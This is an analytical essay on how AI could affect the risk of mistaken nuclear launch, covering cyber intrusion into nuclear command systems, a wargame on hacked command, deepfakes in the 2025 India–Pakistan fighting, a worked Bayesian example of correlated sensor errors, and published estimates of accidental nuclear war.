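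By Schelling's reasoning, a government gives in to a nuclear threat when p × L > V, where p is the probability of war, L is the loss from war and V is the value of what the adversary demands. Suppose the loss to the United States from a nuclear war with North Korea would be 20V. A 10 per cent risk of war then has an expected loss of 2V, so Washington should give in.

Now suppose American hackers have secretly disabled most of North Korea's missiles, reducing the loss to 5V. At the same risk, Washington's expected loss is only 0.5V, so it stands firm. North Korea still believes its missiles work and expects Washington to give in if it pushes a little harder, so it raises the risk to 15 per cent. Washington's expected loss rises to 0.75V, which is still not enough to make it back down. North Korea might stop if it knew about the hack, but Washington cannot reveal the hack without losing the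 advantage.

The outcome changes if the rival finds the intrusion. If the rival cannot repair the damage in time, Gartzke and Lindsay think it might accept a compromise or fire whatever weapons it still controls. If it can repair the damage, the two sides again agree about their relative strength, but the rival has learned how hostile the other side's intentions are. A false alarm could have similar effects. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between a strong state and a weak one, because the strong state is more likely to succeed in an intrusion and the weak one is less likely to notice it. They consider the added risk of nuclear war very small, but worth attention because such a war would be so destructive.

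Their argument assumes that the attacker knows how well the intrusion will work, which is doubtful. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best delay a nuclear launch, because a state with enough time would find other ways to send the order. If the attacker mistook that delay for permanent disarmament, both it and its victim would be overestimating their own strength.

Limited evidence suggests that states have wanted such a capability. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, a secret American programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained during the Cold War. It reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet submarines. The details are sketchy, and nobody has shown that it would have worked. Today's AI would make it much easier to imitate a commander's voice. A backdoor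 in a warning model would also suit an attacker who needed secrecy.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

The best experimental evidence on these dangers comes from a wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. About 70 per cent of players were American, and 16 per cent had technical or policy expertise on nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour seized a disputed region. In the second, which 97 teams played, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

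The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a cyber weapon with a "high probability of success" in cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams with a vulnerability learned that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon against them.

| What the team had | Teams in second scenario | Attacked the neighbour's NC3 with a cyber weapon | Used nuclear weapons |
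|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | Just over 30% of the two groups without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | (included above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Based on the percentages, about eight teams did in the second, and all of them had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, all eight would have been in the two exploit groups only about four times in 1,000, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence of a real difference, because it amounts to about five teams against three.

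In the first scenario, teams with an exploit were also more likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. About 40 per cent did so, compared with 28 per cent of the others. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces or their command system, and 39 of these plans included the cyber weapon. About half of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players said they chose the cyber weapon because it seemed less escalatory than the alternatives.

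Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of being hacked. Teams with an exploit had some reason for confidence, since their instructions said it would probably work. Teams with a vulnerability read almost the same description of their neighbour's exploit, and their instructions said it was unclear how to fix the problem, but some assumed they could. Teams without an exploit had less reason to rely on one, yet nearly a third included one in their plans.

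Some players on vulnerable teams said they had not used nuclear weapons because they doubted they could, which makes those teams' restraint less reassuring. A real government in that position might look for another way to launch, and some teams did. One gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network. Another planned to switch its command system to "an autonomous level". Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams took such steps, so the game does not show how common the temptation is.

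The game also leaves out important parts of the problem. Teams learned about the vulnerability from a briefing sheet at the start, rather than by discovering an intruder during a crisis. They made one set of decisions per scenario, and their opponent never responded. The game therefore could not test whether an unsuspecting rival would go too far, though it does support the first half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, that a secret advantage makes its owner bolder. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon far more powerful than any they thought likely to exist.

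### False information from a third party

A third party could also set two nuclear-armed rivals against each other. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, according to Acton, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. If Washington found malware in its nuclear networks during a crisis with China, it might similarly blame China for code that Russia or North Korea had planted.

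AI makes it easier to provoke a nuclear crisis with a forged recording, without hacking anything. Suppose a militant group wants a war between India and Pakistan and releases a recording in which a Pakistani commander seems to declare a nuclear alert. Indian intelligence doubts the recording, but India takes a few precautions. Pakistan sees them and moves some launchers to safety. Indian satellites photograph the launchers, which makes the recording look genuine. The forgery only has to be plausible for a few hours, because by then both sides are reacting to real movements.

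Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that such a recording circulated during the fighting of May 2025, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They cite no source for either claim, and no established news outlet appears to have confirmed them, so both should be treated as unverified.

A different forgery from the same conflict is well documented. India began missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir had killed 26 people. A video then spread in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found on 9 May that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the lip movements (Chatterjee, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). However, Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation,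 thought the lip movements were nearly perfect. She told the Australian broadcaster ABC that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words showed the video was fake (RNZ, 2025).

Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* names The Statesman and the Free Press Journal among the Indian outlets that believed the video, reported the admission and later removed their stories. Newsrooms were also misled without AI. RNZ reports that several outlets used footage of a 2023 naval drill as evidence that the Indian Navy had attacked Karachi.

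There is no public evidence that any of these forgeries changed a military or political decision. This is only weak evidence that none did, because records of what the two governments saw and discussed are secret. The documented video would have been a poor way to deceive Pakistan's commanders, who knew how many jets they had lost. A forged recording about a nuclear alert would be more dangerous because the other government could not easily check whether the alert was real.

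Much of the 2025 disinformation came from partisans of India and Pakistan, so it is not a clear example of a third party at work. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes an Indian outlet with more than 450,000 followers on X that urged people to spread any news that harmed Pakistan, "true or false". Such campaigns can still narrow a leader's choices. A prime minister who knows a story is false may find it hard to agree to a ceasefire when much of the public believes the enemy is collapsing.

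### Does the record of restraint apply to nuclear command?

States have usually answered cyber operations without force. Healey and Jervis (2020) find at least as much evidence that cyber capabilities calm international crises as that they cause or worsen them. Their main publicly known example of an armed response is Israel's 2019 air strike on a building used by Hamas hackers. Hamas is not a state, and the building was empty because Israel had given a warning. Buchanan and Cunningham report that studies of real incidents, surveys and simulations have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation.

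Cyberattacks rarely lead to escalation, partly because most do limited damage. A government that can keep an attack against it secret is also under less pressure to retaliate. Lonergan and Lonergan add in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that governments may hesitate to attack a network when they are learning so much by spying on it.

These reasons apply only partly to NC3. An attack that prevented a state from retaliating would do more than limited damage, and secrecy causes the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe. Lonergan and Lonergan treat threats to nuclear command as an exception to their generally reassuring findings. There are also few relevant cases. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, great powers had not faced each other in a military crisis for about two decades, and no government is publicly known to have found a rival in its nuclear command network during such a crisis.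 The evidence of restraint is therefore a poor guide to how states would respond to an intrusion into nuclear command, though it is a good guide to how they respond to stolen files or a disabled power station.

The fear of nuclear war is a stronger reason to expect restraint. Even in the wargame's second scenario, with enemy troops on their territory and a nuclear threat against them, more than nine in ten teams did not use nuclear weapons. But the same players were very willing to hack the neighbour's nuclear command, which suggests that governments may avoid using nuclear weapons yet still carry out intrusions that could lead to nuclear use.

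Acton suggests that states could agree not to hack each other's nuclear systems. Nobody could verify such an agreement in the usual way, but a state that broke it would risk being caught and hacked in return. He points to a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping against stealing commercial secrets, after which American officials reported less Chinese hacking. This precedent is modestly encouraging, because giving up commercial theft is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a chance to disable an enemy's missiles. In the wargame, teams that knew they were vulnerable to the same kind of attack were slower to use their cyber weapon in the first scenario, but 92 per cent used it in the second.

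## How do the three problems combine to change the odds of a mistaken launch?

Automation bias, opacity and interference by an adversary can make each other worse. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, argues that technical flaws in AI and problems in how people work with it often combine to raise the chance of inadvertent nuclear use. SIPRI lists all three problems among the weaknesses of military AI. Neither estimates the size of the combined effect. A worked example can show how the problems interact and which assumptions matter most, but because all its numbers are illustrative, it can't show how likely a nuclear war is.

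### What an alarm means

Suppose the probability of a real missile attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Infrared satellites and radars each detect a real attack 99 per cent of the time, and each give a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. The satellites raise an alarm, and the radars have not reported yet. How likely is it that an attack is under way?

When the satellites give an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1 per cent. The 99 per cent figure is the chance that they detect an attack when one occurs. Imagine 100 million such days. Attacks occur on 1,000 of them, and the satellites detect 990. On the other days the satellites give about 100,000 false alarms, so only 990 of roughly 101,000 alarms are real.

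Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(attack given alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm given attack) / P(alarm)

Here P(alarm) is the total chance of an alarm, real or false. The rule is easier to apply to several alarms if it is written in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack / chance of the alarm if there is not)

The ratio in brackets is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. The alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 101. If the radars then raise an alarm too, and the two kinds of sensor make their mistakes independently, the odds rise by another factor of 990 to almost 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. Independent confirmation is so valuable because, in the 100 million days, both sensors would detect about 980 attacks but both would give a false alarm on only about 100 days.

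### Passing both sensors through one model

Now suppose a single AI model processes the data from both sensors. Where the satellites report heat, for example, it might search the radar data for an echo and accept one it would otherwise have dismissed as too faint. Each sensor still gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, but when one gives a false alarm, the other now does too 20 per cent of the time.

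In 100 million days, false double alarms rise from 100 to 20,000, while real ones stay at about 980. The probability that a double alarm means a real attack therefore falls from 91 per cent to about 4.7 per cent. The radar alarm now multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 5 (0.99 / 0.2) instead of 990, because it adds little to what the satellites have already reported.

There appears to be no published measurement of shared error in warning sensors that use AI, so the 20 per cent is a guess. But even if the shared error were 1 per cent, a double alarm would mean a real attack only about half the time.

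Opacity hides the change because the display shows the same two alarms whether they imply a probability of 91 per cent or 4.7 per cent, and nobody can read the rate of shared error from the model's weights. To show that this rate was below 1 per cent, engineers would need about 300 false alarms from one sensor with no matching alarm from the other. At the rates in the example, the two sensors together would take about 400 years to produce that many.

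A calculation based on real alarms depends just as heavily on independence. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, used NORAD records showing an average of about one serious false alarm a year. If a warning from one sensor were enough for a launch, a false alarm that could start a war would occur about once a year. If two kinds of sensor had to agree, two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other. Marsh divided 27 minutes by the 525,600 minutes in a year and concluded that this would happen about once in 19,467 years. In both cases, the average wait for a mistaken launch would be at least this long, because the president would still have to decide to launch.

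If one in five false alarms came with a matching alarm from the other sensor, the minimum wait would fall from 19,467 years to five. The alarms Marsh counted give reason to doubt that errors are independent, because they include those of 1979 and 1980, when false data entered after the sensors, at a point where one fault can affect the data from both.

### Adding bias and interference

A false double alarm does little harm if the officers on duty recognise it as false. Suppose they used to pass 10 per cent of false double alarms up to their commanders, and now pass on 40 per cent because they have come to trust the model. With independent sensors, commanders would have received 10 false reports of a confirmed attack in 100 million days, or one every 27,000 years. They would now receive 8,000, or one every 34 years, an 800-fold increase.

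The lost independence accounts for a factor of 200 and the bias for a factor of only 4, so training officers to be as sceptical as before would remove only a small part of the increase. Officers may over-rely on the alarms even when they reason correctly from what they have been told. If opacity leaves them believing that the sensors are independent, they will think a double alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real and have good reason to report it.

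If officers pass on every real double alarm, the reports of a confirmed attack that reach commanders would now be correct about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent under the old system.

Finally, suppose that on any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an adversary fakes both signals. This raises the number of false double alarms from 20,000 to about 120,000. The probability that a double alarm means a real attack falls to about 0.8 per cent, slightly lower than the probability for a single alarm at the start.

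This last assumption affects the result more than any other. Faking at that rate would reduce the 91 per cent to about 1 per cent even if the sensors' own errors were independent. That rate is also the least plausible number in the example, because it implies a fake attack about every three years, and few governments would want to provoke a nuclear power into retaliating. At a chance of 1 in a million, faking would hardly change the 4.7 per cent. But using one model for both sensors may make faking more likely, because it gives an intruder a single target.

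### Can lower error rates make up for shared errors?

Schwartz and Horowitz describe the opposing argument, that effective AI could make early warning more accurate and give leaders more time to consider a response. Suppose the model reduces each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to 1 day in 10,000, but the shared error stays at 20 per cent. There would be 2,000 false double alarms in 100 million days, a tenth of the number before the improvement but still 20 times the original 100. About 33 per cent of double alarms would come from real attacks. To get back to 100, engineers would also have to reduce the shared error to 1 per cent.

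The system's users would probably consider it a great success. They would see 90 per cent fewer false alarms from each sensor, but a false double alarm would occur only about once in 137 years. Their experience would give them good reason to trust the model on single alarms, and they might also trust it on double alarms, where it performs worse than the system it replaced.

The case for AI is much stronger if the sensors remain separate. Suppose the model processed only the satellite data and reduced the satellites' false alarms tenfold, while the radars kept their own software. There would then be 10 false double alarms in 100 million days, and a double alarm would be real about 99 per cent of the time. Two separate models might do better still, but not if their developers trained them on the same flawed simulations.

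### How a crisis changes the starting probability

All these results are based on a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack. In a severe crisis an attack is more likely, so the same alarms are more likely to be real. The table compares an ordinary day with a crisis day, when the chance is 1 in 1,000.

| What the officer sees | Chance of a real attack, ordinary day | Chance of a real attack, crisis day |
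|---|---|---|
| One alarm, before the other sensor reports | 1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, 20% shared error | 4.7% | 83% |
| Two alarms, 20% shared error, ten times fewer false alarms per sensor | 33% | 98% |
| Two alarms, 20% shared error and a 1 in 1,000 chance of faking | 0.8% | 45% |

Taking an alarm more seriously in a crisis is reasonable only if the crisis has made an attack correspondingly more likely. Sensors cannot measure how likely an attack was before the alarm. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies this method to American warning sensors, cautions that estimates of this starting probability may be "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence. Leaders have to make that estimate from intelligence that AI may have selected or summarised.

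Suppose the true chance is still 1 in 100,000, but a mistaken intelligence summary convinces leaders that it is 1 in 1,000. If they also wrongly believe the sensors are independent, they will be 99.9 per cent sure a double alarm is real, when the correct figure is 4.7 per cent. An officer could not discover either mistake by looking at the alarms.

Warning procedures can also change in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD judged whether it had high confidence in an attack warning. NORAD gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore be enough. Using the example's figures and assuming independent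 sensors, this rule would then produce about 2,000 times as many false judgements of high confidence as a rule that required both sensors. Blair also wrote that NORAD considered treating an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Under such a rule, a hacker or software fault that only shut down a sensor could contribute to a false warning.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes another safeguard that can weaken in a crisis. Under a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the command may since have replaced, operators who warn American forces abroad of missile launches must take two separate actions to release a report. A site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. This regional warning system accepts more false reports in return for speed, and it shares satellites and ground stations with the system that warns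 the president.

### What the example leaves out

A false report of an attack need not lead to a launch, because a president may doubt it, decide to wait or ask why an enemy would attack at that moment. Marsh points out that officers who have already identified one alarm as false may take a second one as further evidence of a system failure. The example leaves out these reactions, so 800 times as many false reports would not necessarily mean 800 times as many mistaken launches. A government could also change its plans. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies for responding to an attack, on the principle that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is. A state that knew a double alarm was only 4.7 per cent likely to be real would have a strong reason to wait for nuclear explosions before responding.

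The example also does not account for missed attacks. If two independent sensors each missed 1 per cent of attacks, both would miss the same attack 1 time in 10,000. If a shared model caused the second sensor to miss 20 per cent of the attacks that the first missed, both would miss 1 attack in 500. Engineers can set a model to raise an alarm only on stronger evidence, but it will then miss more real attacks. According to the Strategic Command instruction, operators can adjust this balance but can never eliminate mistaken reports.

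Finally, the example leaves out the time AI could save. An officer with three more minutes might use them to telephone a radar site and expose a false alarm. This benefit could be large. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that the United States and Russia both moved their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, which would lengthen the warning of an attack, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Software that gave leaders as much extra time might bring a similar benefit, provided it did not also make the warnings less reliable.

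### Published models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the usual approach is to identify the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster and estimate the chance of each step. Engineers use this approach for nuclear power stations and spaceflight, but Hellman acknowledges that it is difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence.

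Barrett and colleagues used this approach to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning. They combined the rate of false alarms with the chance that officers would pass one on and the chance that leaders would then launch. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) instead started from a list of Cold War mishaps and used Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that one would have led to war. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) examined a long crisis in which both superpowers were prepared to launch on warning.

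| Model | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Minimum average wait for a false alarm that could lead to war | 1 year if one sensor is enough; 19,467 years if two independent sensors must agree |
| Wallace and colleagues | Chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a long crisis | About 50% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yearly chance of a launch because of a false warning | Mean 2%, median 0.9%, 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
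| Barrett and colleagues, if leaders would launch only in a crisis | The same | Mean 1%, median 0.3%, 90% range 0.001% to 5% |
| Lundgren | Chance of nuclear war from a mishap during the 44 years of the Cold War | 34.9%, or about 1% a year |
| Lundgren, without the Petrov alarm | The same | 14.6%, or about 0.4% a year |

Much of the gap between Marsh's 19,467 years and Wallace and colleagues' 50 per cent comes from different assumptions about whether two sensors have to agree. Marsh and Wallace's team also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticised earlier work by Crissey and Sennott for including every conference that NORAD called to evaluate a possible threat. NORAD called 255 of these in 1983, but none led to the next level of alarm that year.

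Barrett and colleagues' results depend heavily on how likely leaders are to launch, about which there is almost no evidence. For crises, the *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper treats every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calmer times they had one relevant case. In 1995 Russian forces mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin did not launch. Their formula turns this case into an average launch probability of one in three. Assuming instead that leaders would launch only once in 100 such cases would make the risk in calm periods about 33 times lower.

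Lundgren's estimate depends on how he interprets Petrov's alarm. He counts it as the only known case in which a mishap was mistaken for an attack, because Soviet procedures should have led to a report that the attack was real. But Petrov did not report an attack, and leaving his alarm out of the model cuts the estimate by more than half. The 95 per cent range is also wide, from 3.5 to 78.3 per cent. Lundgren's comparison of policies may be more useful than his overall estimate. He puts the risk from mishaps at 18 per cent if neither superpower had moved towards launch on warning during the Cold War, and 71 per cent if they had been under pressure to launch on warning throughout.

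Several estimates are close to 1 per cent a year, including an earlier one by Hellman that covers nuclear war from all causes. Their agreement is only limited evidence for that figure, because models that share inputs can share errors, just as sensors can. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman and their false-alarm rates from the same NORAD records that Marsh used. The historical record is also too short to confirm the figure. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch would rule out only an average risk above about 8 per cent a year.

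*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin and collects 60 historical incidents. It gives no overall probability because estimating one would have taken too much guesswork. Historians disagree about how close most of the incidents came to war.

None of these models includes AI. Barrett and colleagues treat most of their inputs as independent, so if AI lowered false-alarm rates, it would look beneficial in their model unless someone also added shared errors. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) provide a method that allows for correlated signals, in a model of an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to warn a leader of an attack or wait for more evidence. Researchers still lack data on how often AI would make the same mistake with two sensors. A military could begin to collect some by feeding an AI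 model false signals from one sensor together with ordinary background data from the other, and counting how often it reports a match.

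## Could AI make nuclear miscalculation less likely?

People and older machines already make serious mistakes in judging attacks. In 1979 and 1980 American officers saw false missiles on their screens, and in 1988 the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. AI would make miscalculation less likely if it prevented more errors of this kind than it caused, but few writers expect that. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used a chatbot to find several hundred publications since 2022. Excluding the US military's own views and work on arms control, most were negative about AI in nuclear weapons systems.

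Optimists point out that the officer on duty may be tired and has a few minutes to judge more data than anyone could read. Software does not get tired, and it can compare every reading with thousands of earlier ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, believe AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, if militaries implement it properly. They also see serious dangers in AI.

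### Uses that could prevent mistakes

The best evidence concerns software that filters out false missile tracks. Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, or about one every seven minutes (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). A trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks found that machine learning could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events. That would leave operators with about one event to examine every half hour.

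Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If the trial had the usual 1,200 false tracks for each real event, only about 83 were real. A filter with a perfect score on those 83 could still have a miss rate as high as about 3.6 per cent (three divided by 83). The filter would also have helped with only some of the famous false alarms. It might have recognised the sunlight that set off the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983, but it could not have helped in 1979 or 1980, because the false data entered after the sensors.

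Agahi describes a use of AI that fits the 1980 alarms better, in which it detects faults from unusual patterns in sensor readings. In 1980 a program could have detected within seconds that the numbers on the screens were inconsistent. To identify the 1979 alarm as false, it would have needed to compare the screens with the data at the sensor sites, as the officers did. Fixed rules could probably perform both checks without AI. No military appears to have published a trial of AI for this purpose.

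AI could also combine evidence sooner. The Pentagon's request for a system to do this, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the software to show its reasoning and where its data came from. An officer could then see that two reports of a launch came from the same satellite. But companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond, and there is no public evidence yet of a system that meets the request. Depp and Scharre say the wording of an alert also matters. If software detects a missile being fuelled, "fueling" describes what it has found, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong.

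Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that faster detection could give leaders time to deliberate instead of making a snap judgement. Nobody has published a measurement of how many minutes AI would save, and radar still could not confirm a missile until it rose above the horizon.

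Finally, AI could warn a person who is about to make a mistake. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a crisis might escalate, but opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions. Models gave erratic advice in crisis games, which is a reason not to let them recommend actions. A program that only pointed out contradictions, such as those between the Vincennes crew's reports and the ship's own data, would be safer.

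Correct advice from AI has improved health professionals' decisions, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether such advice can prevent a mistaken nuclear launch. Researchers could test this by reversing Tao's experiment, giving participants alarming indicators and an aid that correctly reports no attack.

### How trust in AI changes over time

Horowitz compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it really is. Early on, enthusiasm leads people to overestimate it. This does little harm if a military never deploys the technology. If it does, operators may rely on it too much, so Horowitz calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous for strategic stability. The worst case is when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious safety problems.

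Accidents and disappointments may lower people's trust in a technology while it keeps improving. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and this probably hurt their army's performance. In nuclear warning, a trust gap would have the same effect as algorithm aversion.

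With experience and training, people judge more accurately how well an AI system performs. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap, meaning slightly less trust than the system's performance warrants, might still be useful in judging a possible missile attack, because it could guard against automation bias.

If he is right, the same AI system could be dangerous at first and helpful later. He acknowledges that his model is notional and that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. A bigger problem is that operators need feedback to calibrate their trust, and they cannot get it on large nuclear attacks. Their trust may therefore never become well calibrated for the task that matters most. Developers also update software, so experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

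### Why some states have less reason to take risks

Horowitz also argues that militaries have good reasons to be careful with AI. They want weapons that work, they test them strictly, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. AI is hard to validate, which is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. One objection is that militaries use many computers they know could be hacked. Horowitz replies that such a computer works well until someone hacks it, whereas an AI model can also fail because it had poor training data or people use it for the wrong task.

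In his view, how much risk a state will accept depends on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. Suppose two governments each believe they need 20 surviving warheads to deter an attack. The first has 100 warheads on submarines that its rival cannot find. It doesn't need a system that automatically launches its land-based missiles on warning, and such a system would create a risk of launching by mistake. The second government has 40 warheads, all on land, and expects a surprise attack to destroy 90 per cent of them, leaving four. Automatic launch might get all 40 into the air in time, so this government has a reason to accept the risk of a mistaken launch.

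The United States is closest to the first case. Horowitz suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, could stem from its weakness in conventional forces, and that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Like Johnson, he thinks autocrats who distrust their own officers might take more risks with automation.

AI might reduce the second government's fear by making its forces harder to destroy. Horowitz notes that uncrewed aircraft or submarines able to stay out for months could give a small nuclear power a more reliable way to retaliate. Depp and Scharre think that putting nuclear weapons on patrol drones is too dangerous, because a state could lose control of them. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact.

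Large nuclear powers may be less confident than the first government in the example. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Submarines are also not enough if a rival can find them. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* argues that an American attack submarine could destroy a Chinese missile submarine before it launched its weapons. If Chinese leaders agree, Horowitz's argument gives less reason to expect caution from them.

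### Caution and competition

Depp and Scharre warned in 2024 of "creeping automation", in which a military gives machines a larger role through many small steps. For example, software might at first only sort missile tracks, then decide which alerts an analyst sees, and later send some alerts directly to other machines. Each step could pass its own tests. Horowitz's reasons for caution apply best when leaders face an obvious choice, such as whether to automate a launch, and less well when nobody notices how much has changed.

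Depp and Scharre also pointed to Perimeter and Poseidon as signs that other governments may accept risks that American officials would reject. They wanted the Pentagon to write clear rules for AI in nuclear operations. They also asked whether it should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to guard against spoofing and unreliable software.

Two years later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some uses, such as cybersecurity for NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control, mainly China's 2024 statement with the United States.

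Horowitz's argument implies this for a country with a secure submarine force. But the Pentagon might instead be busy with other projects and turn to nuclear uses when it has time. Shanahan expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade if current trends continue.

Competition already appears to be speeding up military AI in general. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to adopt AI faster and stay ahead of its rivals (Machi 2026, *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy*). The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, which weakens Horowitz's point about strict testing. Nuclear systems have to meet higher standards, so this evidence applies to them only indirectly. It is more relevant to the conventional intelligence and targeting software that can influence a nuclear crisis from outside NC3.

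Governments might compete harder over AI if they thought it could let them escape nuclear retaliation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI will not let a state completely dominate its nuclear-armed rivals as long as deterrence holds, but might if deterrence fails. A government that expected a rival to become able to escape retaliation first would have a strong reason to develop AI faster.

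### Time to think or time to strike

In conventional warfare, militaries have mostly used AI to act faster. American military leaders credit the Maven project with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center. A newer tool is supposed to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). National security experts interviewed for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI could leave leaders with less time to decide.

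Conventional targeting is an imperfect guide to nuclear decisions. A commander who waits may lose the target, but a president with secure submarines loses little by waiting to retaliate. A leader who expects to lose most of his missiles within minutes is closer to the commander's position. How leaders use the time AI saves may therefore also depend on how confident they are that they could retaliate after a first strike. Horowitz accepts that faster conventional warfare could push frightened governments towards launch on warning or predelegation, and make their leaders rely more on quick, intuitive judgements.

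### Finding submarines

AI could undermine the confidence on which Horowitz's argument depends if it made submarines easier to find. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies mainly search by sound. Passive sonar listens for the noise of a submarine's machinery, and machine learning can help distinguish that noise from the sounds of waves, whales and other ships.

According to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026), the US Navy tested such software near Hawaii in July 2026. Helicopters dropped floating sensors called sonobuoys, and the software helped crews identify the sounds the sensors picked up. Lockheed Martin, which makes the software, says that a crew can handle eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before, and that operators can retrain the model on a new sound in under five minutes. These figures do not show how far away the software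 can detect a quiet missile submarine.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that any improvement would be gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

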